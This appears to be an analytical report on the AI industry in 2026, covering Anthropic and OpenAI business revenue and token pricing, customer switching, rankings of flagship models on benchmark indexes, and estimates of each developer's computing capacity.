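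Ramp's tech-heavy sample probably exaggerates engineering's share, but Anthropic's own filing also shows that its revenue depends heavily on a few customers. 龙 reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue. Anthropic has since gained many more large customers. Tully counts 11,900 that bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. About 250 customers brought in at least $10 million each over the past year.

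### How use can double while revenue stays flat

Revenue from tokens is the number of tokens sold multiplied by the average price. Ramp found that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month, while businesses' token spending hardly rose. If total spending grew by about 1%, businesses must have bought about 28% more tokens (1.01 ÷ 0.79).

Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens a month at an average of $5 per million, so its monthly bill is $500. If the average price falls by 21% a month for three months, it drops to about $2.47. If the company then doubled its use to 200 million tokens a month, its bill would be $493, and the developer's revenue from it would fall by just over 1%.

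This can happen without any price cut. A company that buys 100 million tokens from a model priced at $10 per million pays $1,000. If it later buys 75 million tokens from that model and 125 million from one priced at $2 per million, it still pays $1,000, but its average price has halved. Ramp's 21% could therefore reflect lower prices, a move to cheaper models, or both. However, the share of spending that went to Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI, rose from 67.7% to 69.5% in October, so companies did not simply abandon expensive models. Profit need not fall when revenue is flat, if the cost of serving each token falls as fast as its price.

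Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) holds quality constant instead. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, whereas the average rate would give about 47-fold over 18 months. These declines don't predict what a company will pay, because companies often spend the savings on better models or longer tasks.

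OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, including an 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna in July. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), lists price cuts, new models and a greater focus on AI agents as reasons for OpenAI's recovery, without quantifying their effects. Over the same quarter, Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Anthropic also added less revenue in dollars, about $5.4 billion compared with about $6.9 billion the quarter before, so the slowdown wasn't just the usual fall in percentage growth as a company gets bigger. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) identifies this as the first time Anthropic added fewer dollars than in the previous quarter. OpenAI added $3.3 billion that quarter.

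It is uncertain how much of the slowdown came from price. According to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, Kharazian blames both Fable's cost and its strict data-storage terms. Mowshowitz puts more weight on weaker models. Anthropic's problems with price, data terms and quality all came in the same quarter, so the revenue figures don't show how much each contributed.

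### Whether customers can leave

Lock-in means that switching suppliers is so difficult or expensive that customers stay even when they would prefer a rival. Anthropic's contracts create little lock-in, since most of its large customers can cut their spending or stop at any time. At least half of the Ramp clients that buy AI already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can move work from one to the other without finding a new supplier. OpenAI could hardly have doubled its business sales in a quarter if buyers had been unable to shift their spending quickly.

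Kitson goes further and says that companies regularly switch suppliers after new releases, but the adoption rates cited in support don't show that. Between May and July, Anthropic's rate rose from 41% to almost 44% and OpenAI's from 39% to around 40%. Both rates rose, so the net change came from firms that started buying AI or added a second supplier. But adoption rates can also miss switching, because a firm that moves most of its work to OpenAI may keep one Claude subscription and still count as an Anthropic customer.

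Fable's slow start is also ambiguous evidence about whether Anthropic's customers are captive. Kharazian says it revealed "a new upper bound" on what businesses will pay, and a supplier with captive customers should have had less trouble charging a high price. But most of what businesses bought from Anthropic that month was its other models, so many customers may have rejected Fable and stayed with the company.

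Agent platforms could make switching harder, because a company that builds its workflows, permissions and data connections on one platform would have to rebuild them on another. VentureBeat found in August that 69% of organisations that had installed OpenAI's platform used it as their main one. But this figure comes from a single survey wave and can't show whether those organisations will stay.

Cloud contracts tie customers more firmly to the cloud company than to the developer. Amazon and Google collect payment from many of Anthropic's customers, and at the end of 2025 they were collecting 60% of what its customers owed. A customer with a large Amazon contract has a reason to buy whatever models Amazon offers, which helped Anthropic while OpenAI was largely absent from clouds other than Microsoft's Azure. Friar says OpenAI's Azure contract had held it back and expects sales through other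 clouds to be a strong boost in 2027. Once the same cloud sells both companies' models, customers can switch models without changing their cloud contract.

Bundles work similarly. A company that pays for Microsoft 365 Copilot will probably keep it as long as it keeps Microsoft's office software, but Microsoft can change the model it runs on. Business customers therefore seem only loosely tied to a particular developer's models, and more closely tied to their cloud and office suppliers. A proper test would follow the same firms' spending, rather than market-wide shares, for several months before and after a rival's release.

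### Growth without switching

A developer can also gain customers without taking them from a rival. Cohen and colleagues used data on seven AI assistants' phone apps to compare the 30 days before and after each of 15 model launches between May 2023 and December 2025. Total daily users rose after every launch, by 13.7% on average, and revenue rose by 12% on average. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, ChatGPT's user base grew too.

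Some increase would have been likely without a launch, because the whole market roughly tripled over the study period. That is an average of about 3.5% a month, well below 13.7%. But growth was uneven, and several launches came so close together that the study may have counted the same growth more than once. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and say their data can't show that launches caused the growth.

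The study leaves out enterprise contracts and API use, and the consumer market it covers looks very different from the business market. In December 2025, Claude had about 0.5% of daily app users, while Menlo estimated its share of American API spending at 40%. A person can install a second free app, but a company that pays for a second model has to budget for it.

Until recently, OpenAI and Anthropic were both growing in the business market. Each added billions of dollars in sales in the third quarter of 2026, so OpenAI's recovery didn't require Anthropic's sales to shrink. But in October, businesses in Ramp's sample barely increased their token spending with either company. If that continues, each company will find it much harder to grow without taking business from the other.

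## Comparing flagship models

Business customers can move work between OpenAI and Anthropic fairly easily, so each developer has good reason to keep its flagship, the most capable model it offers, ahead of its rivals'. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, about three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The ranking differs on other tests, at other prices and for other kinds of work.

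### How test results become a ranking

The Artificial Analysis index is a composite index, which combines a model's results on several benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) into a single score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company runs each model through the same nine tests and takes a weighted average. The score is easy to interpret, but the company needs a result for every model on every test.

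The Epoch Capabilities Index can compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's researchers fit these values to all the known scores at once, so they don't need a score for every model on every benchmark. The estimate for a new model is uncertain until enough results come in. Anthropic's Fable 5 narrowly led the index in June 2026, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

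On Arena, a public website, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Artificial Analysis uses human graders and similar ratings in its test of interactive 3D scenes, where GPT-6.2 Astra has 1318 points and Fable 5.2 has 1271. On the usual chess scale, a model that is d points ahead should win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its contests, so with a 47-point lead Astra should beat Fable about 57% of the time. Votes are good evidence of what people like, but few voters can check whether a long program or legal analysis is correct.

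METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records how long skilled people need for each task and fits a curve of the model's success rate against that time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of eight hours means the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, regardless of how long the model takes. The measure becomes less certain as models improve, because the crossing point moves past the longest tasks in the set.

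The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests AI on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and judge whether a client would accept it, and the score is the share they accept. The index measures commercial value more directly than an exam does, but it requires a lot of human judgement. With 240 projects, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about six points.

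### What version 5 contains

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index on October 27. Four categories of work count for a quarter each.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Complete office projects and produce the files | 15% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Run workflows in business software | 5% | Yes |
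| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source programs | 15% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out tasks through typed commands | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research workflows | 15% | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard questions | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
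| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without guessing wrongly | 15% | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level questions | 10% | No |

The private tests, whose questions or answers are not public, make up 60% of the index, a majority for the first time. This matters because public answers can end up in a model's training text, and the model can then repeat them without being able to solve similar problems. If leaked answers raised a model's score by 10 points on each of the four public tests, its index score would rise by four points (10 × 0.40), which is as large as Fable 5.2's lead over Neon. If all nine tests were public, it could rise by ten points.

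Keeping test questions private is difficult because the tester has to send them to the developer's computers. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed its private questions.

The index's weights are a matter of judgement. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 46% to 42% on FrontierCode and trailed it by 59% to 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each test counts for 15% of the index, so the two differences cancel out, though they wouldn't for a software company or a research laboratory.

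### The order in December 2026

Most flagships let the user choose an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The table uses each model's highest setting. Cost per task is the average cost of running the model on the index's tasks.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | max | 65 | $26.54 |
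| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | max | about 62 | about $5 (estimate) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | xhigh | 61 | $6.44 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 60 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | max | 59 | $10.04 (October) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | max | 57 | about $0.94 |

Fable's figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and the two Gemini models' figures are from its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Astra's score is from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which reports a five-point gain over GPT-6 Astra's 57. GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 per task, and the new Astra's token prices are 20% lower, so it should cost about $5 per task if it uses as many tokens. Sol costs about 15% as much as GPT-6 Astra did.

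Meta and SpaceXAI are further back. On October 27, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Meta's Muse Wonder had already been tested, so it scored 50 at most. Meta is probably ahead of SpaceXAI. Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third and SpaceXAI fourth among developers on September 4, when Google was seventh. In late October, Muse Wonder had 1659 points on AA-Briefcase and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 had 1638, a gap at which Muse Wonder would be expected to win about 53 of 100 comparisons. Both scored higher on that test than Gemini 4 Carbon, which was then first on the whole index.

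### How long first place lasts

The index has had eleven sole leaders in 2026.

| Model in first place | Score at the time | In front from | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | January | About a month |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | February 8 at the latest | About three weeks at most |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | End of February at the latest | About three months, together with GPT-5.5 |
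| GPT-5.5 | 60 | Spring | (see above) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | May 31 at the latest | At least 9 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | June 9 | 45 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | July 24 | 39 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | September 1 | 8 days alone |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 each | September 9 | 48 days at most |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | October 27 at the latest | At least 1 day |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | October 28 | 12 days |
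| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | November 9 | 22 days by December 1 |

The list begins with version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which GPT-5.2 came first, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Provenance Brief's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) dates the next change of leader, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports the one after it. For the spring, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) reproduces the May 31 table. The summer scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* and DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. From September on, the entries come mainly from Artificial Analysis' own announcements, including *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

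There were eleven leading models in eleven months, so each led for about a month on average. Developers held the lead for longer. Anthropic was first, alone or tied, for at least 150 days, from May 31 at the latest until October 28. During most of that period, when a model overtook Anthropic's best, it was another Anthropic model.

Most customers could not use two of the leading models for at least part of their time in first place. Fable 5 was unavailable when Artificial Analysis updated the index on June 16, so Opus 4.8 was the best model available. Fable 5 came back on July 1, so customers could use it for at most 30 of the 45 days it led. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28, Google had opened it only to selected users. The best model available to everyone else that day was still Opus 5.5, which scored one point lower. By the time Neon came out, subscribers to Google's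 most expensive plan could use Carbon, according to a Google slide that the programmer Simon Willison describes.

The September tie came from a new version of the index, not a new model. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3 with a score of 61, five points behind Fable 5.1, as Willison noted at the time. Version 4.3 followed within days, and Artificial Analysis scored both models at 53 on it. On version 5, GPT-6 Astra scored 57, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Fable 5.1 at 50. Astra went from five points behind to seven points ahead because the tests and weights changed. Fable 5.2's score of 65 isn't a decline from Fable 5.1's 66 either, because those scores also come from different versions of the index.

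### Gaps that are smaller than they look

Artificial Analysis estimates a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for its scores, in a passage quoted by a Hacker News commenter. If two scores each have a margin of one point, their difference has a margin of about 1.4 points (the square root of two). Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is larger than that, but Astra's one-point lead over Neon isn't, and neither was Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5 in October. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the scores for June 7, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 57.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57.2. The list above doesn't count that 0.1-point difference as a change of leader.

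The margin of error comes from running the same questions repeatedly, so it doesn't account for chance in which questions were chosen. Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's four-point lead over Opus 5.5 amounts to about three tasks, and a slightly different set could have reversed it. Grading adds some error too. When Artificial Analysis switched to a new AI grader in August, most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

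Effort settings can produce much larger differences. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores for that model from 43 at low effort to 57 at max. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Astra led Opus by eight points at their lowest settings but trailed by one at their highest. Comparing one model at max with another at medium therefore measures the setting as much as the model. More effort doesn't always help. Neon scored 33.4% on GDP.pdf at high effort and 28.0% at xhigh.

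A benchmark is called saturated when it has become too easy to separate the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. A later model has almost no room to do better on either. Easy questions also narrow the gap between models on tests that are still useful. The full physics test, CritPt v2, has 70 questions, and Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of them because seven leading models had solved each one in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models had also solved the 30 dropped questions, their scores would have been 84% and 78%, and the gap would have shrunk from eleven points to six.

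Fable's scores also depend on how testers treat requests that Anthropic's safeguards block. Testers can pass these to another Claude model, known as a fallback, or count them as failures. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the index's tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. If those tasks were of average difficulty and had scored zero, Fable 5's score would have dropped from 64.9 to 59.7, behind both Opus 4.8 (61.4) and GPT-5.5 (60.2). The score with fallback is the better guide for customers who will use the same arrangement, but it partly measures the fallback model. Fable 5.2's score of 65 also includes fallback answers.

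### The best model for a job and a budget

Fable 5.2's lead does not extend to programming. Artificial Analysis has a separate index for coding agents, which tests each model together with the software that lets it edit and run code. Neon scores 59 at $6.86 per task, Opus 5.5 scores 58 at $12.61, and Fable 5.2 scores 58 at $15.47. The scores are effectively level, so the main difference is cost, and Fable costs more than twice as much per task as Neon.

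Fable scores four points higher than Neon on the main index but costs $20.10 more per task. The index mixes pass rates with ratings, but if it were a simple success rate, Fable would complete four more tasks in every hundred for an extra $2,010, or about $500 per extra success. This rough calculation shows how quickly the price of the last few points rises. An extra success may be worth $500 to a drug company but not to a help desk.

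Temporary discounts can also change which model is cheaper. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's Argon and GPT-6 Astra both score 53. Argon cost $1.99 per task with its launch discount and $3.98 at its standard price, while Astra cost $3.26.

Results on GDPx are good evidence that Fable's first place depends on the mix of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields in which they expect the best AI to be most valuable, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. They judged Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and Neon much better than earlier Google models but overrated. GDPx deliberately leaves out industries such as government and real estate, so its ranking is a poor guide for an ordinary office.

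### Models that outsiders can't test

A public ranking shows which developer has released the best model, but not which has the strongest model in-house, because outsiders can test only what developers let them use. A developer may keep a better model back for further testing or for its own research. Claude Mythos 5, for example, was never publicly released, so independent testers could not evaluate it.

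A ranking of public models can greatly understate what a developer has built. On September 3, Google's best public model ranked tenth on the index (Fortune, 2026). Argon matched GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, and Carbon ranked first after 55 days. Developers don't train and test a flagship in 27 days, so Google almost certainly already had Argon, or an earlier version of it, on September 3. Well-informed outsiders also underestimated Google. Before Gemini 4 came out, the research firm SemiAnalysis cited staff departures and poor allocation of compute, and wrote that Google's "odds of reaching SOTA [state of the art] again have dropped to zero."

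An unreleased model isn't always strong. Google's chief executive said Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but it was still unreleased in September.

A model's training data cutoff and release date put a rough limit on how long its developer had it before customers did. GPT-6 Astra's training data ends on April 30, 2026, and OpenAI released it on September 3, so OpenAI had the finished model for fewer than 126 days before release, because some of that time went into training. Staff use is weaker evidence. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had been doubling roughly every month, which suggests how much they rely on AI but doesn't show how capable their best model is.

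Even a modest difference in how long developers hold models before release could change the ranking. OpenAI's flagship gained five points in the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, or about two points a month. At that pace, two extra months of progress would add about four points, which is Fable 5.2's lead over Neon. If Google keeps its models in-house for two months longer than Anthropic does, the two companies' best internal models could be level.

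## Estimating each developer's computing capacity

How fast a developer can build its next flagship model depends partly on how many chips it can use. OpenAI probably had the most computing capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, though Google DeepMind may have had more. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so outsiders estimate the numbers from electricity use, spending and satellite images of data centres.

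### Owned, rented and used

Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total and more than any other company, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none. OpenAI rents the most chips and Anthropic the second most, because DeepMind and Meta's AI lab mostly use chips their parent companies own.

Neither count shows how much computing capacity a developer can use. Google rents many of its chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and uses others for products such as search and advertising. A count of chips in use includes every chip a developer can run for research, training or inference, whoever owns it, so it is the fairest basis for comparison. Ownership still matters, because the owner may be able to take the chips back. Either side can end Anthropic's May 2026 contracts with SpaceX on 90 days' notice,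 according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026).

Developers use several kinds of chip, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts to H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two-thirds of an H100, while Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3. These speeds are theoretical maximums. Memory and the links between chips also affect how much work a data centre does, and some chips in the count may be idle.

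### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the easiest developer to estimate because it has published the electric power of its computing fleet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out the calculation:

1. Start with the published figure for the end of 2025, 1.9 gigawatts.
2. Allow for rounding, for mistakes, and for a 10% chance that the figure includes cooling and other building equipment. The computers then draw between 1.44 and 2.29 gigawatts.
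3. Assume that OpenAI's new chips each year match the mix Nvidia sold, after a delay of about six weeks to six months for installation.
4. Divide the power among those chips. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment. The newer GB200 needs about 2.09 kilowatts but does the work of 2.53 H100s.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The middle result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the interval.

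The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Dividing 1.9 gigawatts by 1.74 million gives about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That is less than a real H100 needs, but a GB200 needs only 0.83 kilowatts per H100-equivalent (2.09 ÷ 2.53). A fleet averaging 1.1 kilowatts would get a little under 60% of its computing capacity from GB200s, which is plausible for a company that tripled its electrical power in a year when Nvidia was selling them.

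OpenAI's spending provides a separate check. It paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year at the rental prices of the time. The two methods use different evidence and their results differ by only 6%, so the OpenAI estimate is probably close.

The same figures show how quickly OpenAI grew:

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
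|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1.1 kW |

Power grew about ninefold in two years, but computing capacity grew 17-fold because newer chips do more computation per watt. The growth between 2023 and 2024 is uncertain because OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts. A figure of 0.2 could mean 0.15 to 0.25, and power could have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 4.3 that year.

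### The other four developers

For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an incentive to understate its rival's capacity. Roughly half of the 1.4 gigawatts probably powered Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

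Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure. Its 2025 cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's, and 42% of OpenAI's capacity would be 730,000 H100-equivalents, below the 90% interval for Anthropic. The bill probably understates Anthropic's year-end capacity, because the company may have added much of that capacity late in the year and because Amazon's and Google's own chips cost less to rent. One Amazon campus in Indiana, apparently built for Anthropic, already had about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

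The DeepMind estimate starts from the chips Google owned, about 4.98 million H100-equivalents. Some were not yet installed, which leaves about 3.42 million running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall, which comes to 1.58 million. The Meta estimate uses the same approach. Meta had about 1.72 million H100-equivalents running, and its AI lab probably used half of them, while much of the rest went to selecting posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users.

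The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has described its two large data centres near Memphis in detail.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its published power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
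| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

The data don't settle whether OpenAI or DeepMind was ahead. DeepMind would have matched OpenAI if it had used 51% of Google's running chips instead of 46%, and Epoch AI thinks the true share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, there is about a 60% chance that OpenAI was ahead.

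OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is much more certain, even though their intervals overlap too. OpenAI spent more than twice as much as Anthropic on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic's figure also includes the chips that Amazon and Google use to serve Claude to their own customers, while OpenAI's probably leaves out those Microsoft used to serve GPT models. Including those might raise OpenAI's figure by up to 25%. Counting both companies the same way would widen OpenAI's lead.

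### What has changed in 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that would give OpenAI about 5 million H100-equivalents, and more if its new chips are more efficient.

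Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic still spends less in total. It spent $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, so it would have to spend about $31 billion in the fourth quarter to match OpenAI's plan for the year.

Anthropic's current capacity is harder to estimate because it pays SpaceX far more than the usual price. Google, another SpaceX customer, pays $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate, or about $4.50 an hour for each. In August 2025, long-term rentals cost between $1.30 and $1.60 an hour. A dollar spent with SpaceX therefore buys about a third as much computing as a dollar did under an ordinary contract a year earlier.

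A rough estimate of Anthropic's capacity has to count SpaceX separately. In the first quarter of 2026, before the SpaceX deal, Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion on perhaps 1.3 million H100-equivalents, an annual rate of about $10,000 each. In the third quarter, $3.75 billion of its spending would have gone to SpaceX for roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, at the original fee of $1.25 billion a month. The other $6.2 billion would pay for about 2.5 million more at the first-quarter price, or 1.9 million if prices had risen by 30%, as they did for rented chips earlier in the year. Anthropic's capacity had therefore probably about doubled since December, while its quarterly spending had tripled since the start of the year. Its capacity could be higher if its newest chips provide more computing per dollar.

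By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the two Memphis data centres, of which about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI's models after Anthropic took its share. Google's contract, which began in October, would reduce that to about 800,000. The current number could be higher, because SpaceX is still building, or lower, because Anthropic kept signing new deals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, based on Anthropic's filing, that these deals reached up to $120.5 billion through 2029 between May and October. The original fee would have totalled about $45 billion over three years.

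DeepMind may well have overtaken OpenAI since December 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Google's whole stock of TPUs was about 3.7 million at the end of 2025. But Anthropic also uses TPUs, and nobody outside Google knows how many of the new ones went to DeepMind.

### Announced, under construction and running

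News reports often describe capacity that doesn't exist yet. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). That is more than five times the power of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025, but a signed lease doesn't mean that chips are installed. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) describes a smaller contract from November, which covers 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years. Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts only starts to deliver in 2027, according to Quartz (2026).

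Spending plans are even weaker evidence of how many chips a developer is running. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July, an increase of more than 40% in five months (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). That increase is little evidence of how many chips OpenAI was running in July.

Anthropic's filing shows how large the gap between contracts and equipment can be. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by June 30 the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, with start dates between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic's strategy is to secure buildings early and choose most of the chips later, so it may not yet have chips for some of these leases. The filing also reports purchase commitments and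 an estimate for future TPUs. These measures overlap, so adding them counts some capacity twice.

Capacity under construction is easier to check, because outsiders can follow a building's progress in satellite images. Epoch AI expects SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027. Chips that have been delivered may not be running yet. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but about 16 million were working if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six.

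Capital spending figures combine all these stages. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For the whole year, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Microsoft had lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

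These totals are a poor guide to which developer has the most compute. Amazon spends the most, but it rents much of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic. Some of the money also goes to leases and power contracts for future sites (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). We can't compare Google's $200 billion directly with OpenAI's $50 billion, because OpenAI is mostly paying rent for one year, while Google is buying equipment that it will use for several. Spread over six years, Google's spending would come to about $33 billion a year, before electricity and staff.

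### Chinese developers

Epoch AI doesn't yet publish estimates for Chinese developers, but MiniMax and Z.ai have disclosed enough about their costs for a rough calculation. MiniMax spent about $180 million on compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent about $190 million in the first six, according to Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*. Annualized, that is $240 million for MiniMax and $380 million for Z.ai. At $1.30 to $1.60 an hour for each H100-equivalent, MiniMax could have rented about 19,000 on average and Z.ai about 30,000.

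The same calculation for Anthropic gives about 540,000, less than half of its December capacity, because it was growing fast. If MiniMax and Z.ai grew at a similar rate, MiniMax ended the year with roughly 40,000 and Z.ai with roughly 65,000. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of two, since Chinese companies may pay quite different prices. Even at double these estimates, each company would have had less than an eighth of Anthropic's capacity.

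ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek are harder to estimate. Epoch AI believes that the five American developers had more compute than any others in 2025 and 2026. If so, each of these Chinese companies had less than SpaceXAI's roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025. This is only an upper limit, so ByteDance, for example, could have been close to it or far below it.

The evidence for China as a whole is firmer. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power, which left fewer than 6 million H100-equivalents for China, SpaceX, smaller cloud companies and the rest of the world. The five American developers in the table were using about 6.1 million in total, almost certainly more than all the chips owned in China.

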